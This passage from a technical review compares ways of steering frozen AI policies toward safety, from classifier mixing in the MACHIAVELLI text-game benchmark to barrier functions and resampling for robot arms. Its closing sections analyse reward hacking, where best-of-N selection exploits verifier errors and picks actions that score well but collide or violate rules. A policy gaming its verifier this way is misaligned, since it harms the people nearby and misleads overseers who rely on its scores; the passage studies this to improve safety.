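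At a weight of 0.8, the totals were 110 and 96. If a mix with no preference either way would total about 103, halfway between them, the classifiers account for a reduction of roughly 7, and the remaining fall of nearly 60 comes from taking control away from the policy.

The classifiers do have a large effect on the harm they target. At a weight of 0.8, deception was 71 when the agents avoided it and 159 when they sought it, and killing was 74 and 144. At half weight, deception was also well below the random player's level, which dilution alone wouldn't explain.

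Almost any interference may reduce the total so much because it breaks agents out of harmful loops. Mujtaba and colleagues note that agents can loop between scenes. An agent stuck in a harmful loop would keep adding violations until it made a different choice, whichever way the interference pushed it. The frozen agents' violations also varied enormously between games. Trespassing averaged 197 with a standard deviation of 325. Nine games with scores of 95 and one with a score of 1,120 would produce those numbers, so a few games may account for much of the high average. Scores for each game would help to test this explanation.

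A score of 100 is also an undemanding standard for a system that understands the story. In the paper's tests, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, a language model from 2023, scored 104 in total, or 97 when told to behave morally. *porting machiavelli to inspect*, a forum post by a developer who moved the benchmark to a newer testing framework, reports that recent Claude models often did little better than random play on particular harms. That test used only one run per game, and one of the models didn't finish the set.

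### Why a small weight costs so many points

Most of the drop in task success happens by a weight of 0.2. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.2 lowers success by 10.5 points, to 19.2, and raising it from 0.2 to 1 lowers it by another 7.3. If the loss were proportional to the weight, success would still be about 26 points at 0.2.

Task success falls partly because mistakes add up over a game. At a weight of 0.2, the classifier picks the action in one scene out of five on average, so the chance that the policy picks all of 20 successive actions is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. In a branching story, one different action can permanently close off a valuable storyline. An agent that learned a route through a single game may not know how to continue from somewhere else. A larger model that understands the text might recover better, so it may not lose as much task success as these small agents.

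The other reason is that mixing interferes even when no harmful action is available. About one action in 200 involves killing, so in most scenes the killing classifier is comparing harmless actions. If their logits are similar, u is close to random play. Suppose a scene has four harmless actions and the policy gives the best one a probability of 0.97. If u is 0.25 for each action, giving it half the weight reduces that probability to 0.61. Over ten such scenes, the chance of always taking the best action falls from 74% to under 1%, without preventing any harm.

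Multiplying the two distributions would avoid this, because a uniform second distribution would then leave the policy's probabilities unchanged. Mujtaba and colleagues call their method policy shaping, after the work of Griffith and colleagues. However, *Guiding Reinforcement Learning Exploration Using Natural Language* (2017) gives the original formula, which multiplies the distributions instead of averaging them.

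Multiplication is also more effective in scenes where harm is possible. Suppose the frozen policy gives a probability of 0.9 to killing the wounded man, and the classifier's distribution gives it 0.01. With an equal mix, the probability of killing him is still 0.455, close to the 0.5 of a random choice between two actions. Multiplying the distributions lowers it to 0.08. The weaker effect of mixing may partly explain why killing stayed near the random level at half weight.

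Some of the loss may also come from sampling rather than the safety score. This would be the case if the agents behind the 29.67 figure always took the action with the highest Q-value, while the mixed agents sampled from the softmax. When two actions have Q-values that differ by 0.5, the softmax gives the worse one a probability of 0.38. A run at weight 0 with the same sampling would show how much of the loss comes from sampling.

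Later work keeps the mixing formula but makes it more flexible. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) allows a different weight at each step, so a designer could in principle leave the policy alone when there is nothing to prevent. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) steers frozen policies towards fairness over a whole trajectory, which a single-action classifier can't assess.

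### Comparison with an artificial conscience

The alternative is to discourage harm while the agent is still learning. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) built what they called an artificial conscience for agents in 25 older text adventures. A language model scores how immoral each action is, and if the score passes a threshold, the program subtracts 10 from the action's Q-value, which is enough to effectively ban the action in most cases. The agent keeps learning with the penalty in place, so it can look for other ways to make progress.

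Average immorality in those games fell from 3.13 to 1.90, while the share of the game completed barely changed, from 3.68% to 3.64%. The agents completed so little of the games that they had little performance to lose. When Hendrycks and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the immorality score instead of using a threshold, immorality was higher, at 2.42, and completion was lower, at 3.08%. They attribute this to noise in the scores. A graded penalty, like the mix, responds even to small score differences between harmless actions, which a threshold ignores.

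Pan and colleagues developed a version for MACHIAVELLI that penalises immoral actions, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking. Mujtaba and colleagues trained one such agent for each of their ten games. The table compares these agents with the mixed ones. It omits physical harm because the paper gives two different figures for it at half weight, 85 and 104.

| | Artificial conscience | Mix, weight 0.2 | Mix, weight 0.5 | Weight 1 |
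|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 27.65 | 19.2 | 15.6 | 11.9 |
| Total violations | 105.7 | 106.0 | 100.1 | 94.7 |
| Killing | 102 | 104 | 101 | 50 |
| Deception | 98 | 92 | 79 | 65 |
| Intending harm | 114 | 98 | 75 | 47 |
| Non-physical harm | 124 | 110 | 89 | 59 |
| Stealing | 105 | 103 | 93 | 71 |

Mujtaba and colleagues claim "superior alignment" in their introduction but call the two methods comparable in their results section. The artificial conscience looks better on total violations and points. It matches the mix at a weight of 0.2 on violations and scores 8.5 more points. Raising the weight to 0.5 lowers the mix's violation total by a further 5.6, but the mix then scores 12 fewer points than the conscience. The paper's significance tests compare the mixed agents with the original point-trained ones, not with the conscience, so it is unclear whether the difference of 5.6 is more than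 chance.

The conscience results also show that these games force less of a trade-off between points and violations than the mixing results suggest. The conscience removes most of the violations in excess of random play and loses only 2 of the original 29.67 points. Some scenes require a violation to make progress, but they can't explain why the mix loses 10 points at a similar level of violations.

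The case for mixing is stronger when the designer cares about one particular harm. At half weight, it lowers deception by 19 more than the conscience does, and intended harm by 38 more. For killing, there is almost no difference until the weight is much higher. Mixing can also address a new concern without changing the agent. Someone who wants less spying can train one classifier and use it with every game, whereas the conscience would need new training in each game, which takes several hours per agent.

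But the comparison of individual harms favours mixing somewhat, because each mixing figure comes from an agent steered away from that harm alone, while the conscience has to handle all the harms in a single agent. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from deception and one other harm at half weight, deception fell only to between 88 and 90, compared with 79 when they targeted it alone. Average points also fell, from 15.6 to 14.1.

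The experiment changes two things at once. The conscience is applied during training and uses a threshold, while the mix is applied to a frozen policy and uses graded scores in every scene. Subtracting the conscience's penalty from the frozen agent's Q-values would show which difference matters more. This form of reweighting would leave the policy's probabilities unchanged in any scene without a flagged action.

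Combining the two methods gave little extra benefit. At a weight of 0.2, mixing lowered the conscience agents' total violations from 105.7 to 104.0 and their points from 27.65 to 18.3. The point-trained agents scored nearly the same at that weight, with 19.2 points. Mixing disrupted whatever the conscience agents had learned about earning points with less harm roughly as much as it disrupted the original policy.

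### Less killing, more deception

Steering away from one harm also changes the others. Mujtaba and colleagues measured rank correlations between the attributes across their steered agents. Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm and stealing tended to rise and fall with power-seeking, so reducing one of them may reduce the rest. Killing and physical harm were especially closely correlated, partly because the benchmark also labels every killing as physical harm.

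Agents that killed and injured less tended to deceive and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that this is because the alternative to a serious harm in the stories is often a milder one. For example, a player who doesn't attack a guard may have to lie to him. A classifier trained only on killing gives the lie a good score because nobody dies.

Many people would welcome that exchange, but the total counts a lie and a killing equally, so an agent that lied every time it would otherwise have killed could have the same number of violations as before. Killing is also so rare that halving it barely affects the total. Even agents that used the true labels for their target only brought total violations down to 82, although their scores for killing and deception were 30 and 34.

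The designer therefore has to decide how bad each harm is compared with the others. The paper's formula gives every targeted harm equal weight. A designer could weight killing more heavily than deception, but a warning about deception would then have less effect in scenes where nobody's life is at risk.

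## How can continuous actions be steered toward safety?

Masking, reweighting and mixing all start from a list of actions, each with its own probability. Policies for robot arms usually output velocities or joint positions instead, which can take any value within a range. They often plan several time steps at once, in a block called an action chunk. A typical chunk covers ten time steps, with seven numbers for each: three for the hand's movement, three for its rotation and one for the gripper.

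Many of these policies generate their chunks by flow matching, in which a trained network turns random numbers into a usable chunk in small steps, often ten. To train the network, developers take a chunk x₁ from a demonstration and a random chunk x₀, and blend them into (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁, where t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished action. The network receives the blend and learns to predict x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. To generate a chunk in N steps, the policy adds 1/N of the predicted direction at each step. Different starting noise leads to different chunks, so the policy still has an action distribution. Diffusion policies work similarly, also removing noise step by step. π0.5, a widely used flow-matching policy, takes camera images and a written instruction as input.

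### The target

Let π(a) be the policy's probability density for an action chunk a, and let C be the set of chunks that keep the rule. For continuous actions, masking sets the density to zero outside C and renormalises the rest. If the rule instead assigns each chunk a graded penalty L(a), reweighting gives the tilted density, proportional to π(a) exp(−w L(a)), where w is the safety weight.

Both formulas are hard to sample from because no program can go through every possible chunk and the policy doesn't output π(a) directly. The simplest exact method, rejection sampling, draws whole chunks until one is safe. If one chunk in 500 is safe, this takes 500 draws on average. *CS-Pi* (Bhattacharya, Kroemer and Tulsiani, 2026) tested this method on a simulated agent that had to cross a plane around new obstacles. Rejection sampling used about 74,000 network evaluations per run, compared with 456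 for the unmodified policy, and with a limit on the number of redraws it still reached the goal safely in only 79% of runs.

### Projection to the nearest safe action

Projection draws one chunk and, if it is unsafe, moves it to the nearest chunk in C. This guarantees that the final chunk satisfies the rule if the program describes C correctly and finds a point inside it. But because projection minimizes the distance between the two chunks rather than the change to the policy's distribution, which masking minimizes, it may return a chunk that the policy would almost never choose.

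Bhattacharya and colleagues isolated this problem by training a flow-matching policy whose actions form two equal clusters in a plane, then blocking the left cluster with a disc. Of 500 draws, 241 landed in the blocked cluster. Projection moved all of them to the edge of the disc and none to the free cluster on the right. The median draw moved to a point where the policy's density was about 35 times lower than at its original position. Rejection sampling, which follows the restricted distribution, moved 92.5% of the blocked draws to the free cluster.

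AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, built for robot arms, applies a similar correction to each finished action. A vision-language model names the object most likely to get in the way, and depth cameras locate it. The program then fits one ellipsoid around the object and another around the robot's hand. The distance h between the ellipsoids serves as a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger. The rule is

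dh/dt ≥ −10h,

so the hand may close a gap of 1 centimetre at no more than 10 centimetres per second, and a gap of 1 millimetre at no more than 1 centimetre per second. Among the actions that obey this limit, AEGIS picks the one closest to the policy's. If the policy moves the hand at 30 centimetres per second towards a flat obstacle 1 centimetre away, and at 10 sideways, the filter cuts the first speed to 10 and keeps the second. If the policy heads straight for the obstacle, there is no sideways motion to keep, and the hand slows to a halt in front of it.

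Hu and colleagues also built a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, with 1,600 simulated episodes in which household objects stand near the target or in the arm's path. π0.5 alone avoided collisions in 17.1% of episodes and completed the task in 57.8%. With AEGIS, it avoided collisions in 68.9% and completed the task in 67.5%. Task success rose because the unmodified arm often knocked over an obstacle, which hid the target or blocked the way to it. Episodes continue after a collision, so a completed task may still have involved one. The rates imply that at least 36% of episodes with AEGIS were both collision-free and successful, compared with at most 17% without it.

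Although the average doesn't show it, task success on long tasks, such as putting two objects in a basket, fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can leave the arm in a position rare in the training data, such as unusually high above the table, and that the policy may then behave erratically.

AEGIS includes a proof that the hand never touches the obstacle, but about three in ten episodes had a collision. The proof assumes that the system picks the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids enclose both the obstacle and the hand. Hu and colleagues attribute the collisions mainly to misidentified or poorly measured obstacles. The forearm and elbow can also hit things, because the rule covers only the hand.

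### Pushing the action while it forms

Gradient guidance intervenes earlier, pushing the partly formed action at each generation step in the direction that lowers a safety penalty, such as a collision penalty that grows as the arm nears an obstacle. A yes-or-no rule has no gradient to follow, so the designer has to replace it with a smooth penalty. Guidance therefore discourages violations but does not guarantee that none occur.

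Guidance also has to estimate an action's cost before the action is finished. For a small safety weight, the exact push is the average of the cost's gradient over all the finished actions that the noisy one could become. Computing this average takes too much computation, so guidance averages the possible actions first and then takes the gradient at that single point.

Suppose a policy passes an obstacle on the left, at a = −1, or on the right, at a = 1, equally often. The obstacle fills the space from −0.5 to 0.5. A fifth of the way through generation, at t = 0.2, the noisy action has the value 0.3. By Bayes' rule, it belongs to the right-hand route with probability 0.55 and to the left-hand one with probability 0.45, so the average finished action is about 0.09, which is inside the obstacle. Guidance based on this average pushes the action to the right, although the correct push is zero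 because both routes are safe.

Here the push does little harm, because it only favours one good route over another. But suppose the obstacle reaches from −0.5 to 1.3 and blocks the right-hand route. At t = 0.8, a noisy value of 0.7 almost certainly belongs to that route, so the estimate of 1 is now accurate. Guidance pushes the action to the obstacle's nearest edge, at 1.3, where the policy never goes, even though the left-hand route is free.

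The two averages agree if the cost is quadratic. Otherwise, Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that the error is at most half the variance of the possible actions times the fastest rate at which the cost's curvature changes. Both factors can be large when enforcing a safety rule. The variance is largest early in generation, when changing routes is still easy, and the curvature changes faster as the cost is made to resemble a sharp boundary. In their planar test, guided runs were both safe and successful 98% to 100% of the time in the three scenarios where one safe corridor dominated. The rates fell to 15% and 7% in the two scenarios where the only safe passage was narrow and the policy rarely used it.

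The same averaging also fails without an obstacle. A seven-joint arm can place its hand at the same point with its elbow in different positions. Bhattacharya and colleagues found two such arm positions whose hand locations differed by 0.02 millimetres. Averaging their joint angles put the hand 31 centimetres from both locations.

### Barriers inside the generation process

*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) applies barrier functions while the actions are being generated. After each of the ten generation steps, the program adds up the velocities in the chunk to predict where the hand will be at each of the next ten time steps. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the program finds the smallest change to the velocities that keeps all ten positions far enough away, which takes less than a millisecond,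 and passes the corrected chunk to the next generation step. The network can then adapt the rest of the chunk to the detour. The correction also begins before the hand reaches the obstacle, whereas AEGIS considers only the next movement.

The table compares the methods on SafeLIBERO in the version where the policy controls the hand's position but not its rotation.

| Method | No collision (%) | Task success (%) | Success on long tasks (%) |
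|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 unchanged | 18.7 | 50.9 | 35.8 |
| AEGIS | 77.9 | 68.1 | 43.8 |
| Barrier during generation | 82.8 | 81.6 | 76.8 |

This comparison favours the newer method in two ways. English and colleagues took the obstacle positions from the simulator, while the figures for AEGIS match those Hu and colleagues obtained with cameras. The newer method's robots also seem to have had more time. Hu and colleagues ended episodes after 300 steps on all but the long tasks, but English and colleagues report average lengths of up to 484 steps on some of the shorter tasks. The gain on long tasks is large enough that correcting during generation may well help, but measuring how much would require running AEGIS with the same obstacle positions and time limit.

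Early in generation, a chunk is mostly noise, so a collision predicted from it may have nothing to do with the action that eventually forms. In *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions*, Gadginmath and Allibhoy (2026) therefore start with a loose limit and tighten it until it matches the safe set at the last step. They prove that the finished sample is safe, and report that every sample was safe in their tests, which included robot manipulation. At every generation step, their method solves a small optimisation problem to find the correction that meets the limit while adding as little as possible to the KL divergence from the original policy. Minimising each step's addition doesn't necessarily minimise the total, for much the same reason that masking one step at a time differs from conditioning on a whole safe journey.

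### Project, add noise and generate again

CS-Pi is the method that Bhattacharya and colleagues propose for sampling from the restricted distribution. It uses projection to find out where safe actions are, then lets the policy generate a new action near there. The steps are:

1. The policy generates a chunk.
2. The program projects it onto the safe set and measures the distance δ between the two chunks.
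3. If δ is close to zero, the robot executes the policy's own chunk.
4. Otherwise, the program blends the projected chunk with fresh noise. The chunk's share is n = k / (k + δ), where k is a positive number the designer chooses, and the noise makes up the rest.
5. The policy resumes generation from time t = n, and the program returns to step 2 with the new chunk.

With k = 10 and δ = 2.5, n is 0.8, so the policy repeats the last fifth of its generation process. With δ = 0.1, n is 0.99, so the new chunk stays very close to the projected one. If no chunk is safe after a set number of rounds, the robot executes the projection of the last chunk.

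In each round, CS-Pi draws the new chunk approximately from the policy's density multiplied by a bell curve of width δ/k near the projected chunk. A very small k makes the curve so wide that CS-Pi becomes rejection sampling, and a very large k turns it into projection. The formula is exact only if the resumed generation samples correctly from all the finished actions that fit the noisy one, which a deterministic generator may not do. Bhattacharya and colleagues also have no proof that the rounds converge, so the method may not reach the restricted distribution it targets.

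CS-Pi came close in the test with two clusters. It moved 85.9% of the blocked draws to the free cluster and hardly changed the policy's density at the median draw. Rejection sampling took the same amount of computation because about half of all draws were already safe, so this test shows how accurate CS-Pi is but not how much computation it saves.

In a harder test, a simulated arm moves a cube from a shelf to a table, with obstacles that were absent in training. The results table covers 150 runs per method, with each method at the best settings Bhattacharya and colleagues found for it. Trust Sampling is a form of guidance that limits its adjustments according to how reliable the estimate is, and SafeDiffuser and SafeFlowMatcher apply barrier functions during generation.

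| Method | Safe success (%) | Goal reached (%) | Collision (%) | Seconds per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy unchanged | 3.3 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 4.6 |
| Gradient guidance | 32.0 | 32.0 | 0.7 | 22 |
| Trust Sampling | 53.3 | 60.7 | 12.0 | 90 |
| Rejection, up to 100 draws | 34.7 | 68.0 | 38.7 | – |
| Projection | 55.3 | 58.7 | 6.0 | 49 |
| SafeDiffuser | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.3 | 164 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 44.7 | 48.7 | 8.0 | 167 |
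| CS-Pi | 81.3 | 84.7 | 3.3 | 76 |

With guidance, the arm almost never hit anything, but guidance also kept it from reaching its goal in two thirds of the runs. With CS-Pi, the arm reached the goal more often than it did under the unchanged policy, and it rarely collided.

CS-Pi's safe success rate of 81.3% is probably a little high, since four more evaluations with the same k gave between 70.7% and 78.7%. CS-Pi also had a final projection that the other methods lacked, and without it safe success was 74.0%. The lowest of these figures, 70.7%, is still 15 points above projection alone.

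Most of this gain seems to come from the policy repairing projected movements so that they still led to the cube. Switching routes probably explains little of it. On the shelf, n averaged 0.994 in the first round, so CS-Pi added very little noise and each new chunk stayed near the projected one.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also measured how likely the executed chunks were under the policy. CS-Pi's actions were about as likely as the unchanged policy's, with median log-likelihoods of 9.68 and 10.00. Projection made actions less likely, with a median of 8.45. CS-Pi's average was higher than the unchanged policy's, at 17.96 against 15.02, because of a minority of very high values.

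Some tests favoured CS-Pi less clearly. In the planar task, SafeDiffuser was safe and successful in all runs and CS-Pi in 99%, with similar likelihoods. When π0.5 controlled a real arm to put an apple on a plate, CS-Pi succeeded safely in 11 of 20 trials, projection in 8, guidance in 5 and the unchanged policy in 2. CS-Pi's three-trial lead over projection could easily be chance.

The real-arm trials also show the guarantee's limits. About 74% of chunks were safe from the start, so the robot executed them unchanged, and another 21% became safe after one or more rounds. For the remaining 5%, the robot executed the final projection. An exact projection would guarantee safety, but in half of these chunks the planned path still entered an obstacle's marked box by 9.7 millimetres or more. These chunks were also much less likely under the policy than those from ordinary projection.

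### What the computation costs

Most of the extra time on the shelf task went into geometric calculations. Projection and the unchanged policy both ran the policy's network 240 times per run, but projection took more than ten times as long because it had to find a collision-free position for the whole arm. CS-Pi needed only 31 more network evaluations than projection, but it had to repeat the geometric calculations. On the real arm, CS-Pi took 0.143 seconds per step, compared with 0.099 for projection and 0.069 for the policy alone.

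AEGIS needs far less computation, about a third of a millisecond per step, because it handles one obstacle and one movement at a time with a single linear constraint. Its vision system adds to that.

A designer can also use CS-Pi with a graded penalty. In step 2, instead of projecting, the program then picks a point that balances a lower penalty against staying near the policy's chunk. Bhattacharya and colleagues tested this on an arm that had to reach a point, preferably with its hand facing down. With CS-Pi, the arm did both in 65.6% of runs, compared with 6.7% for guidance at its best setting, and it reached the point as often as with the unchanged policy. But the joints' peak acceleration was about 14 times higher, which could be a problem on a real machine.

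### Building the limit into training

Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ActSafeGuard*, apply the same correction during training and deployment. Their policy is not frozen, because they fine-tuned all the parameters of π0.5. Their limits restrict the joint angles of a two-armed robot and, in some tests, how far each joint may move in one time step.

ActSafeGuard shortens any generation step that would cross a limit. If x is the current chunk, d the next step, and each limit i has the form aᵢ·x ≤ bᵢ, the largest permitted fraction of the step is

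α = minᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ·x) / (aᵢ·d),

taken over the limits that the step moves towards. The program multiplies d by α or by 1, whichever is smaller. For example, if a joint is at 0.9 radians, its limit is 1.0 and the step would add 0.4, then α is 0.25. If the starting noise lies within the limits, every later step does too, so the finished chunk always complies.

The program shortens the whole step, so when only joint angles are limited, a joint near its limit also slows the other joints in that time step. During training, the network can learn to avoid this by choosing a direction that runs along the limit. When Ma and colleagues stopped the training signal from passing through α, the trained policy still kept every limit. However, its success at placing a shoe under angle and movement limits fell from 98% to 3%. On another task, with angle limits only, success fell only slightly, from 97% to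 95%.

The table gives π0.5's average task success over four tasks, with 100 episodes each. Clipping cuts off whatever exceeds a limit in the finished action chunk. GaugeFlow trains the policy in transformed coordinates, where the permitted region becomes a ball. It requires fixed limits.

| Method | Angle limits (%) | Angle and movement limits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without limits | 75.25 | 75.25 |
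| Projection at each generation step | 74.75 | 76.25 |
| Clipping | 77.25 | 76.75 |
| GaugeFlow | 75.00 | – |
| ActSafeGuard | 80.25 | 81.50 |

Every method stayed within the limits at every time step except the unconstrained policy, which did so in only 51% of steps for angles and 48% for both. ActSafeGuard's lead over clipping in task success is 3 points in the first column, which could be chance, and 4.75 points in the second, a little over twice its standard error. With a second model, Fast-WAM, ActSafeGuard averaged 82% and 83% success in the two settings, roughly the same as the unconstrained version's 83.25%.

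Projection and clipping also barely reduced task success with π0.5, unlike projection in the shelf task. Ma and colleagues took their limits from the smallest and largest values in the demonstrations, so the policy had learned from movements that already complied, and corrections probably didn't have to change its actions much. Avoiding an obstacle in the middle of the usual path requires a much larger change, and ActSafeGuard's simulated tests don't include such an obstacle.

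Shortening a step takes little computation, but Ma and colleagues trained π0.5 for 50,000 steps on four high-end processors. *PolyFlow* (2026) illustrates how much time such training can save during generation. In a maze-planning test with ten generation steps, its model with built-in constraints took 0.58 seconds, compared with 0.32 for an unconstrained model and 7.56 for SafeFlow, which corrects the path with barrier functions during generation. This saving is most useful for limits that rarely change, such as the range of a joint. A method that works on the frozen policy can respond immediately to a new obstacle, such as a glass left on the table that morning.

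## What happens when the safety score is wrong?

Every method so far predicts what an action will do, and the prediction can be wrong. SafeDec lost less than four points of constraint satisfaction when the robot's movements were slightly off. In the text games, most of the actions that the classifier flagged as killing were harmless. Such errors do more damage when a program uses the score to search through many candidate actions, because the search favours actions whose scores are too high.

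### Choosing the best of N candidates

Best-of-N is the simplest search of this kind. It draws N candidate actions from the frozen policy, scores each one with a program often called a verifier, and executes the one with the highest score. The method suits robot arms because it needs neither a list of all possible actions nor a gradient. However, it can only choose from the actions it has drawn. If one in 50 of the policy's action chunks is safe, a set of 75 contains at least one safe chunk with probability 0.78.

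Soft best-of-N draws the winner at random instead, and picks candidate i with probability

exp(β sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β sⱼ),

where sᵢ is its score and the sum runs over the N candidates. At β = 0, all candidates are equally likely, so the robot behaves exactly as the policy would. As β grows, the method turns into ordinary best-of-N.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces this version for language models and proves that, for a fixed β, the distribution of the chosen output approaches p(a) exp(β s(a)) / Z as N grows. This is the earlier reweighting formula, with β as the safety weight, so soft best-of-N can approximately reweight continuous actions using only samples. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the approximate and exact distributions is at most sinh²(β/2)/N. With 75 candidates, this bound is 0.02 at β = 2 but 73 at β = 10, so the guarantee is useful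 for strong weights only if N is very large.

### Why the top score is usually too high

The winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, which economists call the winner's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to best-of-N. A candidate can score highest because it is good or because the verifier overrated it, and a larger set of candidates contains more extreme errors.

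Adding candidates can improve the choice even as the verifier overestimates the winner's score by more. Suppose the candidates' true scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the verifier adds an independent error from the same distribution. The winner of five candidates has an average predicted score of 1.64 and an average true score of 0.82. With 75 candidates, these averages rise to 3.39 and 1.70, so the overestimate and the true score both roughly double.

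The result is different if the largest errors belong to bad actions. Suppose a robot has to put an apple on a plate while someone's hand rests on the table, and the policy draws three kinds of movement:

- Ordinary movements are slow and safe. They make up 78% of draws, and both their true and predicted scores are 0.5.
- Good movements are quick and safe. They make up 20%, and both scores are 0.8.
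- Flawed movements hit the hand. They make up 2% and have a true score of 0, but the verifier has the hand in the wrong place and gives them 0.9.

Best-of-N picks a flawed movement whenever the set contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ᴺ.

| N | Ordinary | Good | Flawed | Average predicted score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
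| 5 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| 75 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.18 |

As N increases, the predicted score keeps rising, while the true score peaks at N = 7 and then falls sharply. Researchers call this reward hacking. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-N and a broad class of similar methods, the average true score changes direction at most once.

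Soft best-of-N limits the damage. With β = 8 and a very large number of candidates, the robot chooses a flawed movement with probability 0.14, and the average true score is 0.62. Raising β improves the average true score only while true and predicted scores are positively correlated among the actions the robot tends to choose at the current β. In this example, the correlation reaches zero near β = 8, so raising β further lowers the average true score.

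### π0.5 with a faulty verifier

Khattar, Liu and colleagues tested best-of-N with π0.5 in simulation in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026). They used a version of π0.5 that the developers of LIBERO-Safety had fine-tuned for that benchmark. In LIBERO-Safety, a robot arm must complete household tasks while gripping objects in permitted ways and avoiding obstacles and simulated human hands. The team tested 20 tasks at three levels of difficulty, making 60 cases, and ran each case ten times for every verifier and every N, from 1 to 75.

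The verifier is a copy of the physics simulator. It predicts the next five control steps for each candidate and computes

w_S × S + w_T × T,

where S is a safety score between −1 and 0, T is a task-progress score between −1 and 1, and both weights are 0.5. S falls with each predicted violation. T rises when the gripper approaches the target object, grasps it, lifts it or carries it towards its goal. The robot executes the winner's first five steps and then chooses again.

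Khattar and colleagues added errors only to the verifier, so the robot always moved correctly. One faulty verifier introduced random errors with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres into the predicted positions of objects. The other two simulated an arm that responds too weakly or too strongly to commands. The perfect verifier used the same scoring rule without errors. The table shows the results at N = 75, with 600 episodes for each verifier.

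| Verifier | Safe success (%) | Episodes with a violation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (N = 1) | 43.8 | 10.3 |
| Perfect | 49.8 | 4.5 |
| Position errors | 44.5 | 9.8 |
| Arm too weak | 48.7 | 7.8 |
| Arm too strong | 47.8 | 9.5 |
| Average of the three faulty verifiers | 47.0 | 9.1 |

On average, the faulty verifiers raised safe success about half as much as the perfect verifier did, but reduced violations only a fifth as much. If the episodes are independent, both of the faulty verifiers' improvements over the unsteered policy are small enough to be chance. The perfect verifier's reduction in violations is nearly four times its standard error.

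Even with the perfect verifier, half of the episodes did not end in a safe success. The safe success rate had already reached about 50% with N = 5 candidates, and adding 70 more hardly helped. One likely reason is that the verifier checks only five control steps ahead, in episodes of up to 200 steps.

Across all 60 cases, choosing among 75 candidates with a faulty verifier was no worse than using no verifier. The reversals appear in particular groups of tasks. In the human-safety tasks at one difficulty level, with a verifier that simulated too strong an arm, safe success fell from 82% to 70% as N rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Khattar and colleagues chose this group and their other examples to illustrate the effect after seeing the results. Each percentage comes from 50 episodes, so the drop in safe success is only 1.4 times its standard error. With 18 runs per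 case instead of ten, safe success fell from 77% to 64%, while it stayed above 80% with the perfect verifier.

The average predicted score in this group also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so the group isn't a clean example of reward hacking. Obstacle avoidance with position errors is a clearer one. As N rose from 30 to 75, the winners' predicted score rose from 0.182 to 0.202, while their true score fell from 0.0229 to 0.0217 and safe success fell from 32% to 20%.

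The most extreme failure was on a task where the robot had to place a frying pan. With the perfect verifier and many candidates, it succeeded every time, so the policy was drawing good actions. With position errors, it almost never succeeded at any N. The scoring formula helps explain this. A candidate gets the full approach score for moving the gripper 8 centimetres closer to the object, which is less than the typical position error, so the highest approach score probably went to the candidate whose error happened to favour it most.

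### Violations that the verifier predicts, and violations that it misses

The robot can choose an unsafe action for two reasons. The verifier may predict the violation, but the action still gets the highest total score because it makes so much progress. Khattar and colleagues call this an accepted unsafe choice. Or the verifier may fail to predict the violation, which they call a missed unsafe choice.

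Even with a perfect verifier, the method can choose an unsafe action if its task progress outweighs the safety penalty. Under the paper's formula, one violation in five steps lowers the safety score S by 0.2, and carrying an object 5 centimetres closer to its goal raises the task score T by the same amount. With equal weights, an action that brings the object 6 centimetres closer and commits one violation scores higher than a safe action that makes no progress. Doubling the safety weight would reverse this choice. The paper's text, however, describes the penalty as −1 per violation, which would take far more progress to outweigh.

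Raising the safety weight can't correct for a violation the verifier misses. The verifier gives the action S = 0, so the weighted safety score is zero at any weight. A higher weight could even make the robot choose actions with missed violations more often. When the weight rules out an action with a predicted violation, the robot takes the best-scoring action that looks safe, and the verifier may have missed a violation in that one.

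To isolate missed choices, Khattar and colleagues studied safety-first selection, which discards every candidate with a predicted violation and takes the remaining one with the most progress. Best-of-N becomes this rule as the safety weight grows without limit, provided at least one candidate has no predicted violation. They replayed saved decisions from 40 of the cases with position errors, using the first 5 to 75 candidates of each set. The number of decisions that led to a missed unsafe action rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75.

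Part of that rise may come from how Khattar and colleagues counted. At N = 5, they left out the 268 decisions in which no candidate looked safe. At N = 75, every decision had a candidate that looked safe, so the count includes all 268. These were probably among the more dangerous moments. If a quarter of them led to missed violations at N = 75, they would account for the whole increase of 66.

The results with the other two verifiers don't have this problem, because the number of decisions was almost the same at every N. Missed choices rose from 17 to 50 when the verifier simulated too weak an arm and from 16 to 42 when it simulated one that was too strong. These runs used the ordinary weighted score, but safety-first selection would have made the same choice at each of those decisions, because a candidate that wins on total score and has no predicted violation also has the most progress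 of all the candidates that look safe.

Missed choices are rare at any single decision but common enough to matter over a whole episode. With position errors, the 60 cases produced 20,035 decisions at N = 75, or about 33 per episode, so the 161 missed choices in 40 cases amount to roughly one in every hundred decisions.

### Softer selection and new weights

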